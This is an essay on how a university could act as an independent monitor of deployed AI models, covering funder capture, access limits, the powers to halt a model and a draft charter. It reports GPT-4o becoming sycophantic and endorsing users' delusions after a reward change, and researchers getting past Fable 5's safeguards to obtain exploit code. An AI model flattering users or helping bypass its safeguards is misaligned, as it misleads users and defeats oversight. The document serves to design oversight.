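People who favour universities often cite tenure, the permanent appointment that makes a professor very hard to dismiss for an unpopular conclusion. This is an advantage for someone who must announce that a popular product is hurting people. But tenure covers only a minority of those who would do the monitoring. Programmers, data managers and junior researchers usually have contracts that end when a grant does. At Duke's clinical trials institute, employees outnumbered faculty by more than five to one.

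Tenure also protects a professor's job but not the research project. A professor whose finding offends a funder stays employed but may lose the staff, data and computers needed to repeat it. So a university monitor could reasonably put tenured professors on the panel that reaches conclusions, as long as it doesn't assume that the people who supply the evidence are equally protected.

### Publication, secrecy and records laws

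Academics' careers depend on publishing. Most medical schools surveyed in 2005 would not let a drug company veto a paper, and the same principle would help a university resist an AI company that wanted to hide a bad result. But monitors must sometimes withhold findings, for instance while a company fixes a flaw in a model's safeguards or analysts check a weak signal.

Some universities refuse confidential work, and a company is unlikely to share much with them. Those that accept it need a fixed limit on how long a company can delay publication, so that it can't use confidentiality to block findings indefinitely. They also have to keep material safe on an open campus, where visitors come and go and many groups share the same machines. Collecting only totals, as Sentinel does, would reduce this problem.

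Public universities may also find it harder to keep company data confidential. Binghamton, as part of the state, is subject to New York's freedom of information law, which generally does not cover private universities. The RAISE bill exempts incident reports that companies send to DIGIT, even if DIGIT passes them to another government body. Data that a company gave Binghamton directly would need another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, and the company's lawyers might not want to rely on it. But a journalist could use the law to request the university's contract with the company and check how independent the monitor was.

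### Student labour and permanent staff

University research relies heavily on doctoral students, who are cheap and often very good but poorly suited to monitoring. A student needs original results for a thesis, and repeating a weekly count that hasn't changed doesn't produce them. Students also leave after a few years, taking with them their knowledge of how the system works, and many will want jobs at the companies they have been monitoring. Term dates are a smaller problem, but a model released in late December will still need monitoring over the holidays.

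Monitoring involves a lot of routine work. Suppose a monitor tracks 50 kinds of harm in each new version of a model, and people have to read about 120 flagged conversations for each kind, as in the earlier example of a doubled rate of harm. At five minutes per conversation, that is 500 hours of reading per version. If five companies each released a new version every month, the reading alone would occupy about 18 people full time.

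Academic trial units faced the same problem, since a drug trial has to continue during exam periods. They solved it by employing permanent professional staff for the daily work, while professors designed the studies and interpreted the results, often part-time. An AI monitor would also need permanent engineers, statisticians, security staff and trained readers, with a career path that didn't depend on publishing papers.

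A permanent staff needs steady funding, which many trial units got largely from drug companies. New York has a possible alternative, because the RAISE Act makes large developers pay fees to fund state oversight. If some of that money went to the centre, developers would help fund their monitor without choosing it. The state has not announced such a plan, and a $30 million gift will not support a large professional staff for long.

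Empire AI can't make up for a shortage of people. Hochul says the centre will have "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector", which will help with research and with testing models that anyone can download. But a company's closed model runs on machines the company controls, however many processors a university owns. Sorting the 99,000 conversations needed in the same example would be a small job for a system of that size, but getting them would be harder.

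### Hospitals

Only a university with a medical school is well placed to recruit volunteers who would share both their conversations with AI models and their medical records, in a study overseen by an ethics committee. Such a study would provide, on a small scale, the missing data on how AI use relates to harm.

New York has institutions that could study how chatbots affect users' health. The state university system has four academic health centres and five hospitals, and Empire AI's members include the medical school at Mount Sinai. Researchers could look for delayed treatment after bad medical advice from a chatbot, or for worsening mental health among heavy users, although they would have to allow for the possibility that people use a chatbot more because they are already unwell.

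Such a study would miss deliberate misuse and would be too small to detect rare harms. With 100,000 volunteers, a harm affecting 1 in 10,000 users a year would produce about ten cases annually, and some of those people would have become ill anyway. For more common harms, the study could provide evidence that neither METR nor an auditor could easily collect. The centre has not announced such a study.

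## How could AI companies capture a university monitor?

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, and this rarely involves bribery. A university might go easy on an AI company because it hopes for a donation, relies on the company for data or can't afford a lawsuit. The people involved may sincerely believe they are being fair. Each of these pressures has already arisen in medical or social media research, and AI academics already face most of them.

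### Money to the institution

Company-funded research tends to favour the company, even when the methods look sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

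The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), so some of the bias probably enters when people interpret the data. It can also enter before a study starts, for example if a company compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival.

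Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. Lundh and colleagues also rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers on harms, which would be a monitor's main concern. The ratio for harms was 1.37, with an interval of 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether funding makes a difference.

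A university monitor could count harmful conversations accurately and still make its funder's model look better than it is. It might track harms that the model rarely causes, or compare a new version with an unusually bad old one, and an inspector who checked only the counts would miss either problem.

Money that a university only hopes to receive can also create a conflict of interest. In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in hereditary blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, wanted to study deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body. The drug had shown promise in a pilot study, according to the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers. The drug company Apotex supported larger trials. When Olivieri came to believe that the drug was failing some patients and wanted to warn them, Apotex ended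 the trials in 1996 and threatened legal action.

CAUT's *Independent Inquiry Needed in Olivieri Scandal* reports that the University of Toronto, where Olivieri was a professor, was meanwhile seeking a $20 to $30 million donation from Apotex. According to Canadian Book Review Annual's *The Olivieri Report*, the hospital relied on false testimony when it announced that it would refer allegations against her to the university and Ontario's medical licensing body. The inquiry eventually supported her.

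The association represents academics, so it was not neutral. But the university clearly had a conflict of interest, whatever its motives, because a university hoping for a gift of that size has a reason to stay out of a dispute with the donor. Scientists kept arguing about deferiprone, which the FDA approved for some patients in 2011, but Olivieri had a duty to warn her patients whether or not her view of the drug prevailed.

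AI companies now donate to universities and sell to them. In March 2025 OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a consortium of institutions that included Duke and Oxford. A month earlier, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. A contract like that gives the university some power as a customer, but a campus monitor that found the product harmful would also be criticising its own administration for buying it.

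Computing credits can create more dependence than cash. A professor can spend a cash grant with any supplier, but credits work only on the donor's machines or models, so a laboratory that builds its experiments around them would struggle to continue if it fell out with the donor. New York's centre is less exposed to this risk than most because it can use Empire AI's computers.

A university may also own part of a company it monitors. Endowments often invest in start-ups through venture capital funds and may not publish what those funds hold. If a monitor's finding lowered the value of an AI company in which the endowment had invested, the endowment would lose money. Not knowing about the investment would protect the researchers' judgement, but the administrators who set their budget may know about it.

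### Money to individuals

Fees, shares and second jobs give academics a personal stake in a company, as Merck stock did for the chair of VIGOR's monitoring board. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Of those with traceable funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies at some point. The figure includes research grants, which tempt academics less than fees do, and it predates the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT.

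An academic can earn much more by turning a research project into a company. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies often quote when they do well. In 2025 its creators formed a company, now called Arena, which raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Arena sells evaluation services to AI companies, including some that it ranks.

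Academics who had graded AI models at a university now owned shares in a business that the graded companies could hire, and the university had invested in it. None of this shows that the rankings became less honest, but the staff of a university monitor could face the same temptation if they built a popular test. A ban on personal fees, like the one at Oxford's trial department, would not remove that temptation, because the reward would come later and from investors.

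### Access granted by permission

A company can decide what researchers are able to study even if they refuse its money. Seventeen outside academics began working with Meta's researchers in 2020 to study how Facebook and Instagram affected users during the US presidential election. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison followed the project for three years as an independent observer. In the journal *Science*, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the academics' position as "independence by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model.

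In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner explained that the academics had the final say on methods and on how to interpret the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. So they could study what happened when users left Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but not whether a redesigned Facebook would do less harm.

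Because these academics refused Meta's money, they also couldn't handle the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often get that access by becoming temporary employees. These academics declined, so they checked code and watched over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran the analyses. They were in much the same position as professors in a drug trial whose sponsor keeps the database.

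The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic mentioned that the data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that the company could have provided network data. Another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

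Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and many of the resulting headlines implied that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the academics had a good reason to agree. Wagner noted that they could have begun with a broader study of what people saw on Facebook, and that its lead author, an assistant professor, needed the paper for a tenure case.

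The academics had more success in resisting Meta's publicity. They refused to meet its public relations staff and got the company to hold back a statement by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, that it had wanted to release before the papers. When the statement appeared, Wagner, some of the researchers and *Science* objected that Meta was overstating or misdescribing the findings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to the title of its print package, "Wired to Split". The journal replied that it considered its presentation fair.

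Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintains that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, supports part of that claim, stating that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, which the team registered in advance. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's academic leaders, stressed the value of the data in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Wagner agreed that the studies probably could not have happened any other way. He and Meta differ mainly over whether researchers are independent if the company can refuse their requests.

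### The dispute over Facebook's algorithm

One of the first papers compared Facebook users who saw posts in chronological order with users who kept the normal algorithm. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of what people saw with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, which seemed to show that the algorithm protected them from misinformation.

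In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. The paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Using another set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

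As a rough calculation, suppose untrustworthy content had a share of 100 units in the chronological feed and 59 in the algorithmic feed, which is 41% lower. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, only 22% lower than in the chronological feed. The real correction is probably smaller, because the changes began around the start of November, well into the experiment. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. False claims may have surged after the election, which could have led Bagchi's team to underestimate the effect of the changes.

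The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their main conclusions still stood. They had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might have given different results. Meta insisted that it had been open about the changes. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports Wagner as saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

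Meta had not kept the changes secret, and there is no evidence that it made them to influence the study. But an experienced team working closely with the company published a comparison without telling readers that Meta had changed one of the things being compared. AI companies also adjust their models and safeguards frequently. If a company tightened a filter for a few weeks, a monitor that didn't know could mistake the effect for a lasting improvement. A company that knew when the monitor was measuring could time such a change to mislead it, a risk that Bagchi and colleagues raise for social media.

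METR and Transluce work inside AI companies by invitation. A university monitor that relied on such invitations could lose its main source of data after one unwelcome report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will explain the company's records to them. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI dismissed him around the start of October 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

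OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR.

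The three give a different account. Korbak reported that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and they say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

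Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and the three have an interest in their own version. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators during the investigation. If that is right, other employees have good reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, whatever these three did.

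The letter expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR is now one of its embedded assessors. But a university monitor working under Apollo's restrictions on contact with employees would hear mostly from people the company had chosen.

### Control of publication

A company that can block a report has less need to influence the people who write it. In 1987 the manufacturer of Synthroid, a thyroid drug that dominated a market worth $600 million a year, approached Betty Dong at the University of California, San Francisco, about comparing it with three competing preparations. Both sides expected Synthroid to prove better, but by the end of 1990 she had shown that all four were equivalent. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes what happened next. Rennie was himself involved, as a deputy editor of *JAMA*, the medical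 journal that eventually published the study.

Boots, which had taken over the manufacturer, spent four years attacking the research. It complained to the chancellor and several department heads. The university investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before that date. Her contract prohibited her from publishing without the company's written consent, and the university's lawyers had told her that the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

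The university's rules had forbidden such a clause all along. They allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a paper, or longer if it wanted to file a patent, but no veto. Dong had assumed that the clause was routine, and nobody had to review such contracts centrally until 1993. A university lawyer initially told her that it was unlikely to cause trouble. A new lawyer took a stricter view when another company was about to buy Boots's drug business and any damages might have been very large. Most medical schools said in a later survey that they would refuse to let a sponsor veto a paper, but a similar policy had not protected Dong.

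The company then published a reanalysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit her team. The lead author was a company employee and an associate editor of the journal that printed it. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. Under pressure from the FDA, the company stopped blocking Dong's paper, and *JAMA* published it in 1997. Dong's team had estimated that switching patients to the cheaper preparations could save $356 million a year. The estimate assumed a switch for only half of the prescriptions (Los Angeles Times, 1997).

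OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers gave it a similar power. Its newer agreements are less restrictive, but terms vary by evaluator, so a university would still need to check its own contract.

A company can also mislead the public by choosing which of several honest results to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only one score. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score was typically off by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Researchers create the same problem when they test a trial's results repeatedly and stop at the first good one.

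Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that Arena had published its policy on private testing in 2024, and that it made sense to list only models the public could use. The last point is reasonable, and new votes on a released model would gradually correct a lucky score if Arena excluded votes cast before the release. Several of the critics also had an interest in the dispute, because they worked for Cohere, whose models appear on the leaderboard. But letting every company test privately still favours those with enough money and staff to test many versions.

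### Hiring

People who hope to work for a company may avoid offending it, even if it has promised them nothing. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A university monitor would probably rely on graduates of the same PhD programmes for much of its technical work, and many would expect to work next for a company they were monitoring.

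People already move both ways between evaluators and AI companies. METR hired from Anthropic, and two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had previously worked for evaluators. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

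That defence has some force, since the Meta academics suffered from not knowing what to ask for. Former evaluators also don't always become loyal to their new employer. Balesni and Wang ended up accusing OpenAI of discouraging safety work. Their case could still teach ambitious researchers to be cautious. Hiring's effect on a monitor would be hard to measure, because it would mostly be questions that people decided not to ask.

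### Lawsuits and political pressure

Lawsuits can exhaust a research group even if it wins every case. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied abuse of social media, including false claims about elections. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a Republican-led congressional committee accused academics, technology companies and government agencies of colluding to suppress conservative speech, which they denied. Conservative groups sued the Observatory or its researchers three times. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the cases cost Stanford millions of dollars, and that the committee included students in its demands for documents and published their names.

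By June 2024, the founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory had left, Stanford had not renewed the research director's contract, and other members of the eight-person team had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. Platformer reported that the lab would no longer study elections. Stanford disputed that it was dismantling the lab. The observatory said that outside pressure had not shut it down, that its founding grants would soon run out, and that staff would continue to examine misinformation around the 2024 election.

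Both explanations could be partly true. The lab was becoming more expensive to defend just as its money was running out, and a new donor might well have hesitated to support a group facing lawsuits. The pressure came from politicians and activists, not from the companies the lab studied. But an AI company could use the same methods, or benefit if politicians who opposed regulation used them.

In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was supporting them. The subpoenas may have been a normal part of the lawsuit, but a small organisation still has to pay someone to answer one.

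A university has more lawyers and money than a small non-profit, but its lawyers work for the university rather than the monitor, as Dong discovered. The university also has far more to lose than the monitor does, so it might prefer to settle with a company, or let a troublesome professor's project run out of money, to protect the rest of its research.

### The case for working with the companies

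A monitor that refused all contact with AI companies would be safe from most of these pressures, but it would learn little about how people use AI. King and Persily (2020), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, argue that private companies hold data of great value to social science but usually withhold it from researchers to protect privacy and trade secrets. They propose formal partnerships between companies and academics. Facebook agreed to the first and provided data with privacy protections.

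The dispute over Facebook's algorithm supports their argument. Bagchi's team used a dataset that King had helped create and Meta had shared with academics. Meta had no part in the study, but its earlier cooperation with some researchers let others challenge work it had funded. However, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so critics could use it to examine the 2020 election but not to check what Facebook was doing in 2024.

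Funding bias doesn't prove capture either. Lundh's figures are averages across many studies, so they can't show that a particular academic gave in to a sponsor. Oxford took large sums from Merck and still reported that Merck's niacin treatment harmed patients. The Meta studies also passed Wagner's scrutiny. It makes sense to check an academic's work when a company has funded it, but it would be unfair to dismiss the work for that reason.

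These examples are more reassuring about research than about monitoring. An academic who falls out with a company can usually move to another subject, and the published paper remains. A monitor needs new data from the same company every week, so each report could affect its access to the next set. It would also find it harder to leave, because then nobody would be watching on behalf of the users.

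### What disclosure can fix

Universities and journals usually respond to conflicts of interest by asking people to disclose them, but disclosure works much better for some of these pressures than for others.

| Source of pressure | What disclosure can reveal | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Money to the institution | Grants, credits, contracts and known investments | Hopes of a future gift |
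| Money to individuals | Fees, shares and second jobs | Plans to start a company later |
| Access by permission | The terms, and requests the company refused | The company's power to refuse |
| Control of publication | Veto clauses and redactions | The missing findings |
| Hiring | Previous employers | Jobs people hope to get |
| Legal and political threats | Lawsuits and subpoenas | The cost of answering them |

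Disclosure is most useful for payments already made, because others can then act on the information. If a professor owns shares in an AI company, the university can keep that professor off the panel that judges its models. A public contract would also let outsiders check for a veto clause before the research began, which might have prevented the dispute in Dong's case.

A company can still control access when a monitor's rules and funding are public. Meta's project had published rules and an observer who could attend meetings and read internal documents, and readers knew that Meta had paid. But the academics couldn't hold the raw data or make Meta provide what it had refused. Transluce's planned record of refused requests may embarrass OpenAI into sharing more, but Transluce can't use it to force OpenAI to share.

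## What rules and powers would a credible university monitor need?

Stopping an AI model can mean anything from undoing a recent update to cutting off every user. A company may readily undo an update but go to court to keep a product on sale, so a monitor needs to know which kind of halt it is asking for.

### Ways to halt a model

| Action | Example | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back an update | OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 | The latest changes |
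| Switch off a feature or block a type of request | Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some cybersecurity requests to an older model | Some legitimate uses along with the harmful ones |
| Limit who can use the model | Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations | Access, for everyone else |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 | The model and anything that depends on it |

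A company can also cancel a release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with a new Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Governments sometimes ask for limits too. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

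A rollback is usually the least disruptive option, but it works only if the company has kept the old version ready to run. The old version may also have faults that the update fixed, such as a known way to bypass its safeguards.

None of these measures fully works once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its download page and cloud companies can stop offering the model, which would cut off many casual users, but nobody can find and delete every private copy. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of GPT-4o that if it had been an open model, "you can't roll these things back". A monitor would have to do its most important work on such a model before release, because afterwards it could only warn people.

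### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how an update made its model sycophantic. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of rewards in the model's reinforcement learning, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited the model's flattery.

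OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

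The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Most users therefore had the flawed version for three or four days.

An outside monitor with usage data could have spotted the change quickly if it had been counting how often the model endorsed bad ideas. Suppose the old version did this in 5% of conversations where people asked for personal advice, and the new one in 10%. In 3,000 such conversations from each version, the monitor would expect to find about 150 and 300 cases, a ratio of 2 with a 99% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.6. An AI classifier could label all 6,000 conversations in very little time. Having people check 300 of the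 labels, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, or about a day for four readers.

The company could have collected those conversations from ChatGPT almost immediately after the launch, and may well have had enough of them from the A/B test before it. It had the data but hadn't counted how often the responses were sycophantic. An outsider could have made the same mistake, although it would have had less reason to be reassured by users' approval. Public complaints also helped expose this fault, but users would be much less likely to notice and complain about an update that made medical advice slightly worse.

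### Who can halt a model now

Company management makes most of these decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee may also intervene. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, the company said management would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

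*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a stronger power, the authority to halt releases, but Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays". The difference would matter if management refused to delay a release. The committee has some official backing, because in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure.

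These descriptions cover new releases, and it is less clear what the committee could do about a model already in use. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't mention the committee. The company expected a fairly subtle change, so it may not have regarded the update as a major release that required a briefing.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect a growing share of the company's directors and eventually a majority. The trust's influence over a deployed model is therefore indirect and slow, because it acts by replacing directors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the trust or, at OpenAI, to the Safety and Security Committee.

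The European Commission has a more direct power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which might give a university an official role.

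The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that this duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. An update that merely made a model flatter people might not count, so the Commission could have the power to act but not hear of the problem.

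The United States has no comparable law for withdrawing a model, but in June 2026 its government achieved the same result with export controls.

### Is a professor on a company board like a monitoring board member?

Like a trial board member, Kolter has a university post and expert knowledge, and he keeps his committee's discussions confidential. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to say. But his committee may have more power than a trial board, which can only advise.

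However, he helps to govern the organisation whose models he reviews. He sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI's business, and the committee's other three members are also OpenAI directors. Under the restructuring agreements, safety must come before financial considerations, which should reduce the conflict. But he still shares responsibility for the company, whereas the members of a drug trial board are not responsible for the company whose drug they judge.

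A trial's board also receives a closed report, ideally from an outside statistician, while OpenAI's committee receives briefings from management. Kolter can also observe the for-profit board's meetings and see the safety information it gets. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Staff who could examine usage data themselves would probably help more than another distinguished member.

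OpenAI chose Kolter, and the committee belongs to OpenAI's board, so his job at Carnegie Mellon doesn't make the committee a university monitor. But it would be a sensible place for one to send its findings.

### Advice, publication or a binding halt

| | Private advice | Advice, with a right to publish and notify a regulator | Binding halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if the company agrees | Days, if it takes outside pressure | Hours, unless the company goes to court |
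| Expertise | Recognising harm | Recognising harm and explaining it in public | Also judging who depends on the model |
| Liability | Low | Higher, since the company may sue over what the monitor publishes | Highest, since customers may sue too |
| Legitimacy | The company's consent is enough | Depends on showing good evidence | Needs a legal mandate or the company's prior agreement |
| A mistaken warning | The company can ignore it | Damages the company and worries users | Takes the model away from people who need it |

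OpenAI's expert testers objected to an update in April 2025, but their objection was in effect private advice, and the company overruled them because users liked the update. The objection was vague, and a monitor with measurements would have had a stronger case. But if a monitor can only present its measurements, a company can always decide that its own figures are more convincing.

A monitor's right to publish gives the company a reason to respond, as it did for AstraZeneca when the board monitoring its vaccine trial objected to an announcement. The right to notify a regulator is useful when publicity would do harm, for example if the monitor has found a flaw that criminals could exploit. This right is much less useful if the regulator has no power to act.

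The halt of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows the attractions and the risks of a binding power. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

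The order took effect at once, which would be valuable in a real emergency. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much less capable, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the halt removed very little danger but cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

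Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. The halt also led it to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Without published evidence, outsiders also couldn't judge the government's motives. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards, and that may have been its whole reason. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recalls that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able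 to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

A university with a binding power would face similar doubts about its motives, and it would have less authority than a government and less protection from lawsuits. It might know a lot about harmful conversations but very little about which hospitals or security teams relied on the model.

How certain a monitor needs to be depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the daily harm from leaving a bad version in use, and C the daily harm from halting a good one. Halting does less harm on average when:

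p > C / (C + H)

If undoing an update would do a tenth as much harm as leaving a bad one in place, a monitor should recommend undoing it once the probability that it is bad is above about 9%. If withdrawing a model from people who depend on it would do three times as much harm as leaving a bad one in place, that probability should be above 75%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and they may fall on different people, but the thresholds differ so much that a single standard of evidence for every kind of halt would be a mistake.

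A university monitor would do best with the right to advise, publish and notify a regulator. The company could also promise to roll back an update if results crossed an agreed threshold, which would give the monitor a limited binding power without a new law. The power to withdraw a whole model against the company's will should belong to a public authority that must give reasons and answer appeals.

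### A draft charter: members and money

This draft assumes a university panel that watches the models of one or more companies. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. Appointment. The university appoints seven members for single five-year terms. A company may object that a candidate has a conflict of interest, but an outside arbitrator decides.
2. Funding. Every participating company pays into a common fund, two years in advance and in proportion to its number of users. An independent manager pays the monitor.
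3. Assignment. A third party decides which monitor watches which company.
4. Conflicts. Members and senior staff take no money from AI companies, own no shares in them, and wait two years before joining one they have monitored. The university publishes its gifts, contracts and known investments involving those companies, and does not seek new gifts from them.

The appointment clause stops a company from filling the panel with friends. Because members serve a single term, they don't need to please the company or the university to be reappointed. The conflicts clause would have ruled out the chair of VIGOR's monitoring board, who owned stock in the drug's maker. OpenAI already has protocols on disclosure and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors.

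The ban on seeking gifts is a response to a case at the University of Toronto, which wanted a large donation from Apotex while the company was in dispute with one of the university's professors. Many universities would find this the hardest clause to sign. A narrower ban on gifts to the monitor's own department would be easier to accept, but it would have made no difference in Toronto.

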